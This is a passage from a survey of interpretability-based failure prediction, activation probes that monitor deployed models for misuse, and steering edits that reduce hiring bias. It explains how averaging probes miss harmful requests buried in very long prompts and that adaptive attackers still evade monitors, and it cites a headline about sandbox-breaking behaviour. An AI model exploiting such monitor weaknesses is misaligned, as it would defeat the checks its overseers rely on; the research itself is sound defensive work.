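Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the names task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a range, name the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obey an instruction to hide its knowledge of Harry Potter. They then created ten shifted settings by changing details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol, the spelling or the wording of the request. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, and they built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

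Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in 8 of the 10 shifted settings and raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its own output. Where they tried several versions of a method, the table shows the best one.

| Setting | Model's accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
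|---|---|---|---|
| Names task, names in Chinese | 83% (98% before the change) | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Country task, both examples from Vietnam | 89% (90% before) | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Country task, both examples from Suriname | 72% (90% before) | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, ordinary questions | 65% | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option added | 55% (65% before) | 0.770 | 0.810 |

In the names task, the researchers replaced common American names with the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Its confidence predicted its errors much less well, while the simulation score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

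Much of this advantage came from knowing the location of the causal variable. A probe trained to predict correctness from the last word of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.822 on familiar questions, but this fell to 0.607 with Chinese names and to 0.444, worse than guessing, with a rephrased task. The same kind of probe, trained at the location of the causal variable, scored 0.806 with Chinese names and 0.665 with the rephrased task.

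The near-perfect score is less useful than it looks. To know which answer to expect after a swap, somebody has to decide what the position should be. The researchers allow this to be read off the model's answer or worked out from the question. Anyone who can work it out from the question already knows the right answer and doesn't need to predict whether the model will get it. A few lines of code can also solve the names task and the price task. The experiment provides valuable evidence about mechanisms, but a company would not need the method for tasks this simple.

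In the country task, the model saw two example cities with their countries and then had to name the country of a third city. In the shifted prompts, both examples came from the same country, and some countries disrupted the model much more than others. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy hardly changed, and the model's confidence predicted errors as well as the simulation did. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell by 18 points and confidence became much less informative, but the simulation predicted errors as well as before. The simulation's advantage over confidence was therefore largest when the shift caused the most errors, which is when people most need a warning.

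Ordinary MMLU questions are harder for the method because they cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and nobody has a description of how the model answers all of them. The researchers knew only the mechanism that the questions share, which selects one of the lettered options. A model that is confident in a wrong answer about law can still select it through this mechanism. The mechanism would then appear intact in the simulation, and the wrong answer would get a high score. Knowing the mechanism still helped when the researchers added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A, probably because the change disturbed the format, which is the part they understood.

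The shifts also made the test easier, because each was designed to leave the correct procedure unchanged and the only thing to check was whether the model still followed it. In real use, people also send inputs that call for a different procedure. For example, a customer-service model that handles refunds well may receive a request governed by a new law, and an intact refund mechanism would not show that the model will handle that request correctly.

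### Patterns that predict a behaviour without causing it

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found evidence against this. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could do this by counting, accepting any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by checking nesting, accepting only strings in which every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening bracket. All the training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly with either, and its answers on such strings would not show which rule it had learned.

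The counting and nesting rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't nested. The models disagreed widely on strings like this. About 24% of the models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 models judged these strings by their first bracket alone, though they didn't use this shortcut on the training data, where it would have failed.

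Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention, the weights that set how much a transformer draws on each position in its input. In some models, a component called an attention head treated positions differently if closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones by that point. Every unnested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets has such positions. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on the new ones. However, only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

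The researchers then disabled the attention patterns by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. This made models with one type of head follow the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads helped apply it. Models with the other, more common type followed the rule more. The presence of these heads was therefore a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

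A second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. Here too, an attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, and disabling it made almost no difference to the model's behaviour.

A feature can help predict a behaviour without causing it, just as a barometer helps to forecast a storm. A causal role isn't enough for prediction either, according to Huang and colleagues' results. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not it went on to answer correctly. Causal tests on familiar inputs can also mislead. In the bracket models, disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effect on familiar strings was only weakly related to the effect on new ones (a correlation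 of 0.24).

Causal methods have a practical advantage because they can work with a single model. Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour they already knew in order to learn that an attention pattern goes with a rule. No developer trains 150 versions of a leading model to find such patterns. Even with that many models, three training settings (depth, width and a penalty on large weights) predicted which rule an unseen model followed better than the hierarchical heads did, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85. The heads were more useful for models trained with a combination of settings that was missing from the earlier data, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the settings alone.

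This resembles Blandfort and Pawar's finding that the average behaviour of other models is a good guide to a model's behaviour unless that model differs from the rest. Data on other models is easy to get and often sufficient, and studying a model's internals improves predictions most when there is no similar model to compare it with.

### Larger models and harder problems

Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computing it required. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) adapted Huang and colleagues' methods to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, both larger than Llama-3-8B. Each model read a programming problem and a proposed solution, then gave a one-word verdict on whether the solution was correct. The researchers tried to predict when the verdict was right. They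 trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. They also trained predictors on one benchmark and tested them on a second.

With Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to the causally located directions beat the model's confidence by 0.09 AUROC and the best non-causal method by 0.04 when the programming language changed. With gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others, and no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably from one benchmark to the other. The benefit came from finding the right directions, and swapping activations between inputs added nothing. Campos and colleagues therefore support the part of the earlier result about where to look, but with a much smaller gain. One likely reason is that the variable they located was the verdict itself, which explains very little about how a model judges a program.

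The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, sets a harder prediction task. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. Mathematicians have rewritten each problem as a template with a program that computes the answer, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they need. For example, a geometry problem about one triangle becomes a problem about any triangle whose sides meet certain conditions. Entrants may use the model's weights, activations and word probabilities.

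The organisers tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Guessing would score 50%. A probe on the activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 points, are too wide to rank the methods firmly, but the result gives no sign that an ordinary probe has an advantage. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December. The entries should test interpretability much better than these baselines, neither of which used a known mechanism.

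### Predicting failures from the outside

Black-box predictors, which don't require understanding a mechanism, have also improved. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to adjust any initial estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. A second language model answers simple questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or checks a step. An algorithm then looks for groups of answers whose estimates are consistently too high or too low, and corrects those estimates.

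Information about how a model reasoned can help predict whether its answer is right. A predictor calibrated by topic gave one group of answers to computer security questions an average confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right, so it seemed well calibrated. But where the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictor's overconfidence in the first set and underconfidence in the second cancelled out in the average. On four question-answering benchmarks, adding information about the reasoning reduced the Brier error for Qwen3-8B by 4.5% to 15.0%, compared with calibration by topic alone.

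Fedorova and colleagues' predictor only needs the written reasoning to differ, on average, between right and wrong answers. They don't assume that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The predictor is correlational, much like the attention patterns in the bracket models, and it could fail if new inputs changed the relationship between reasoning and errors. But it works on open-ended subjects for which nobody can write down a high-level causal model. Since the two groups used different models and tasks, we can't tell from their results which approach is better. A fair comparison would test both on the same shifted inputs.

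### From single answers to agents

When an agent makes a long series of decisions, a predictor of its success can look accurate merely by recognising which tasks are hard, a problem that is hidden when predicting answers to single questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, without observing any of the attempts. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 among attempts at the same task, which is no better than chance.

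The same thing happens in large datasets. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind a typical AUROC were between different combinations of task and model. A predictor using only each combination's failure rate could score up to 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors used early in a run, including probes on the activations, scored only 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that a predictor would have to reach about 0.84 to 0.93 on such comparisons for stopping failing runs early to be worthwhile. Predictions improved later in a run and were better for weaker agents.

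This makes some impressive results harder to interpret. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on two small Qwen models predicted failure in a text-based crafting game with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round. On a simulated shopping site, the AUROC of a probe on one of these models rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. If those figures compare attempts at different tasks, the probes may partly be measuring task difficulty. The same doubt applies to the AUROC of 0.81 that Mammen and colleagues' probe achieved on command-line tasks. A measure of difficulty still helps a company decide where to send a task, but it is little help in judging whether an attempt already under way is going wrong.

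Early in a run, there may also be little information about how it will end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked uncertainty signals through long research tasks and found that they barely predicted the outcome until near the end. Agents often gave up one line of search and started another, so their confidence at one moment could be a poor guide to whether they would eventually succeed. An agent's current activations also don't contain the random word choices and web pages still to come. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead trains a black-box predictor to recognise the first critical error that an agent fails to correct. This target is more realistic because the error has already happened when the predictor has to detect it.

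Counterfactual simulation has no obvious equivalent for a whole agent run. It requires a description of the correct procedure, examples that follow it, and a clear answer to check, and a task like "fix this software fault" generally comes with none of these. It might work for a small decision that an agent makes repeatedly. For example, an airline's agent that checks whether a booking falls within a refund period does much the same thing as Llama did when it checked whether a price fell within a range. Researchers could locate the agent's two comparisons, one for each end of the period, and test whether it still makes them when a customer phrases the request oddly.

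Applying such a check everywhere would take a lot of compute. Campos and colleagues used 16 extra passes through the model for each one-word verdict, so checking 50 decisions would take 800. For a rule as simple as a refund period, ordinary software would do the comparison more safely and with less compute. The method would be most useful for decisions that recur often, matter a great deal and are too subtle to program, but researchers understand the mechanisms behind these decisions least.

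## Monitoring deployed models by reading their internal activations

A probe takes almost no extra computing, so a company can run one on every request it receives, whereas counterfactual simulation takes many extra passes through a model to check a single answer. Google and Anthropic have both put probes on their public models to catch people who ask for dangerous help. These probes check the activations of the current conversation for signs of trouble, so that other software can step in before an answer does any harm. They don't forecast how the model will behave in new situations.

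### How a probe works in production

A language model produces a separate list of activations at every layer for each token, and the developer has to choose which lists to use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses one layer about halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) joins the lists from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, because probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

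The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$z_j = w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$. Training on examples labelled harmful or harmless sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The second formula turns the score into $p_j$, a number between 0 and 1. For example, if there are three activations, (2, −1, 3), with weights of (0.5, 1, 0.5) and a constant of −0.5, the score is 1 and $p_j$ is about 0.73.

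A monitor that scores each token has to combine those scores into one decision about the conversation. The obvious method is to average them all. A monitor that runs while the model is still writing can use a moving average instead, so that a single odd token doesn't set it off. Training such a monitor is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph even though only one later turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then score the shared opening as harmless without a penalty, even in the exchange labeled harmful.

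The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score passes a threshold, which the developer chooses using examples kept out of training. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50, a missed attack as 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security as 2. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight because nearly all requests are harmless. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes small probes for different kinds of tool error, and likewise sets each threshold on separate prompts before the final test.

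In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, an alarm from the probe sends the exchange to a second, larger classifier instead of blocking it. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Claude Fable 5 launched with two stages of this kind, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the safeguards on the later Fable 5.2 block a request about hacking or biology, another Claude model answers it.

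Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations to answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model over the same token takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### The Gemini probes and the problem of long prompts

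Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because a programmer checking code for security holes may use much the same words as an attacker. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training examples were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. The standard probe missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones.

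The probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose every token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 4.5, well above zero. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88% of long attacks.

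One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which ordinary text can't dilute. But a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. If each stretch of harmless text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt with 900,000 stretches has a 59% chance of at least one. In the tests, one probe that used the highest score for each of its internal components caught every long attack but also raised an alarm on 44% of long harmless prompts.

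The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then keeps the highest window:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe has learned to give it. A harmful passage keeps its high score however long the prompt is, and one stray token has less influence.

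| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
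| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The group also used AlphaEvolve to search for a better design. This system has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced a probe with an error of 2.53% and had independently found the method of taking the highest score.

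The last row of the table shows a black-box alternative, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and classifies it as an attack or not. According to the paper's text, one of the new probes beat every language model, but in the table Flash scores better than all the probes. The margins of error are wide, so it is safer to call Flash and the probes comparable. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Flash did better on multi-turn conversations, missing 14% of the harmful ones, compared with 26% for the selected probe, which had only 41 multi-turn training examples.

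In a cascade of the two methods, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, Flash is used on 8% of prompts according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. People who try to evade such monitors still sometimes succeed, and the new designs do little to stop those who adapt to them.

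### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector the two companies built. All the performance figures come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability services and so has an interest in the result.

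The detector passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the main one. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations from a middle layer into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses those features to label every token. Rakuten couldn't train on real customer data for privacy reasons, so it trained the detector on artificial messages. The detector scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal data found with the share of flags that were correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to find the personal data. Larger models could match the detector with prompting alone, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 500 times.

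The gap between 96% and 51% shows that a small model's activations can contain far more information than prompting the model extracts. It isn't a fair test of white-box against black-box methods, because the detector had training examples and the prompted model had none. Goodfire also trained a small text classifier on the same task, without using Llama's activations. This classifier matched the detector at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and did better at finding at least half of each piece. Goodfire argues for the detector mainly on practical grounds, because a company already running Llama can add a probe for a new kind of data at almost no added expense and without disturbing the existing probes.

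Running Llama takes extra compute, whereas the main model's activations have already been computed. Llama's activations also contain information only about the customer's message, not about the state of the agent that will answer it. That is enough to find phone numbers, but it would not be enough to find out whether the agent was about to make a mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

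For the Rakuten detector, probes on sparse autoencoder features found more personal data in real messages than probes on the raw activations did. This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier work had found the opposite.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the best-known negative result on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team tested whether probes could recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from their training data. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority.

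The result makes sense because an autoencoder's features only approximate the activations, so a probe on those features loses whatever they leave out. A probe on the raw activations can use all the information in them, but it may do worse when the training data is artificial, because it can also learn quirks that real messages don't share. This might explain the Rakuten result, though Goodfire lists several other possible explanations, including the Japanese text and an autoencoder with fewer features than usual. On English messages alone, the autoencoder gave no advantage.

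For monitoring, the more interpretable representation is usually less accurate. A company might still accept a small loss of accuracy if interpretable features helped its staff see why an alarm went off.

### Invented facts and mistaken tool calls

Probes for dangerous requests and personal data examine what users send, but to improve reliability in the ordinary sense, a monitor has to catch the model's own mistakes.

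A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In 2025, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They used web searches to find false details in a large set of answers, then labelled the corresponding tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B the probes had an AUROC of 0.90. Semantic entropy, a black-box method that has the model answer several times and measures how much the meanings differ, scored 0.71 and took more computation. This is one of the clearer cases of a white-box method outperforming a black-box one, though a search engine could check the same details directly when there is time.

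An agent can also go wrong by failing to use a tool, for example by quoting a share price from memory. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained two probes that read an open model's activations just before it acts. One estimates whether the step requires a tool. The other estimates the risk of the next tool call, which is low for looking something up and high for logging in to an account or sending a message. Software could use these estimates to allow the action, pass it to a person or block it. Mannix (2026) describes the system as a research setup in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*.

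With GPT-OSS 20B, the first probe correctly identified whether a step required a tool 75.3% of the time. About half of the steps required one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of the cases where the agent skipped a call it should have made, but it also flagged 23% of the steps that required no tool.

The risk probe looks better, with an accuracy of 90.3%, but always predicting "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 tool calls were low-risk. The share of high-risk calls it detected is more useful, and that was 49 of 69, or 71%. A bank would not want to rely on the probe alone to stop an unauthorised payment.

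### When almost every alarm is false

The worth of an alarm depends on how common the problem is as well as on the quality of the detector. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that the detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will catch 9.5 harmful requests on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the company blocked every flagged request, about 99% of the people it refused would have done nothing wrong. The selected Gemini probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts, which would mean 7,000 false alarms per million prompts.

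Suppose a second classifier then checks those roughly 1,010 alarms. If it recognises 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 9 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain. Nearly half of the final alarms are real, and the whole system still catches 90% of the harmful requests. The company also runs the expensive classifier on only 0.1% of its traffic.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. But the harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be the confusing ones, so the second classifier may wrongly flag them too. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 1%, 200 false alarms would remain and only about 4% of alarms would be real. A white-box first stage may help here, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less closely related than the scores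 of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

Anthropic tested the full system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds only about 1% to the computation required. A flag rate of 0.05% is 500 requests per million. If only 10 in a million were harmful, as in the example, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

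False alarms make a system less reliable, because a customer with a harmless request gets a refusal or an answer from a different model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards equally strong.

Ordinary mistakes are much more common than attacks, so even a crude detector is useful for finding them. Suppose an agent fails at 200 of every 1,000 tasks, and a probe catches 75% of the failures while wrongly flagging 25% of the successes. It raises 350 alarms, of which 150 are real. Checking 350 tasks at random would find only about 70 failures. The probe could therefore more than double the number of failures a reviewer finds in an hour, though it would be too inaccurate to be useful against rare attacks.

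### Asking a language model instead

The main alternative to a probe is to have a capable language model read the conversation. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialised filters on the market with general models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 had the best overall score, 0.926 out of 1, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and wrongly flagged 18.9%. NeMo worked by prompting an older general model, GPT-3.5. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that recognising misuse takes general ability, which small filters lack.

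None of the filters in that study was a probe on a large model's activations, so the result is only indirect evidence against probes. A probe on Gemini draws on everything Gemini has computed about a prompt, including whatever its general ability contributes. The comparison on cyberattacks is more relevant, and in it the prompted Flash and the best probes performed similarly.

The strongest remaining argument for probes has been that they need little compute, and a newer method weakens that argument. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. This takes little extra compute because the system has already stored its computations for the conversation and only has to process a short instruction and generate a few words. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations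 that a stronger prompted classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also gives a one-sentence reason, which a probe can't do.

Self-assessment comes after the response, however, whereas a probe can interrupt an answer halfway through. It is also better suited to detecting misuse by users than the model's own failures. If a model mistakes an invented citation for a real one, it may repeat the mistake when it assesses its answer. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer and has kept its other classifiers.

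### Good classification or understanding

A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information and that a simple calculation can extract it. It doesn't show how the model represents that information or whether the model uses it. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered requests that the same models had classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. A model can evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without acting on the distinction.

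Building probes doesn't require much understanding of the model either. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce another classifier's outputs. Kramár and colleagues fixed the failure on long prompts by changing how the probe combines its scores, without needing to know how Gemini represents an attack.

Tatsat and Shater examined what their probes rely on. They used a sparse autoencoder mainly for this purpose, even though raw activations gave better accuracy on data similar to the training data. The strongest features for "this step requires a tool" had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Requests full of figures probably need a lookup more often, so these features are useful, but they look more like clues in the text than part of a decision to use a tool. Removing the top ten features changed the probe's prediction on four of ten test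 steps, which confirms that the probe depends on them. Tatsat and Shater did not test whether removing the features would change what the agent does, and they leave that to future work.

A company that only wants fewer bad answers to reach its customers doesn't need to know what its probe relies on, as long as its traffic resembles the test data. If the traffic changes, a probe that relies on numbers in the prompt to detect questions that need a lookup may miss one that contains no numbers, such as a question about a company's current chief executive. Huang and colleagues' probes performed better on altered inputs when they read a variable that the model used to reach its answer, so some knowledge of the mechanism can make a monitor more reliable. It would also help to know whether a signal will survive further training, particularly if the developer trains the model against its own monitor.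 At present, engineers mostly learn where a probe fails by testing it on new kinds of input, as they do with the model it monitors.

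## Changing behaviour by acting on a model's internal representations

A monitor can stop a bad answer, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write another. Researchers have therefore tried to change the behaviour itself, either by editing a model's activations while it runs or by using them to guide its training. Editing activations also tests how well researchers understand the model, because changing a pattern that controls a behaviour should change the behaviour.

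### Finding a direction and editing along it

Steering requires a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. The usual way to find one is to collect text that expresses the concept and contrasting text that doesn't, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$d = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

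The dot product $h \cdot u$ then measures how much of the concept the activations $h$ contain. An engineer can add more of the concept, or project it out, which means subtracting whatever amount is there:

$$h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha u, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (9, 12) on formal text and (3, 4) on casual text. The difference, (6, 8), has length 10, so $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). Along $u$, formal text averages 15 units of formality and casual text averages 5. A new sentence with activations (7, 1) has 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 units. Adding 10 units gives (13, 9), which is as formal as the average formal text. Projecting formality out of the original activations instead gives (4, −3), which has 0 units.

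Zero is a strange amount of formality in this example, because even casual text contains 5 units. Later layers would receive activations unlike any they normally process. A gentler edit sets the amount to the midpoint $b$ between the two averages, here 10:

$$h_{\text{neutral}} = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The sentence's activations become (10, 5). The value along this direction now gives later layers no information about whether the sentence was formal or casual, but it is still within the ordinary range.

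### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied the midpoint edit to hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each person. They changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

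The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The bias came back and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. It persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

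Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using short scenarios written by a language model, not résumés. They then moved the activations to the midpoint along both directions, at every layer and every token. The table averages their results over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points. MMLU, the exam benchmark, measures the loss of general ability.

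| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, Meta details | Gap, Meta details and edit | MMLU before and after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9%, 79.8% |

The edit also reduced the bias when a résumé signalled race through an alumni group rather than a name. Before the edit, Mistral favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory by 7.6 points. Afterwards, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 point. Deleting names from applications, the usual remedy, would not have removed this bias.

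Reading the models' reasoning would have missed the bias too. When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the name, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on open models.

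The edit narrowed the gaps on average but widened some. Under one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted overall. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral went from accepting 34% and 46% to accepting about 33% of both. The experiment did not measure whether the models picked better candidates.

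Simply projecting the directions out worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason. An edit that is safe for one model can break another, so developers have to test it on each model.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The hiring study compared an internal edit with instructions that had already failed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, with results much less favourable to internal edits. It tested whether two small Gemma-2 models could be made to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and reading fluently. The overall score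 is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

They also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in text:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
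| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

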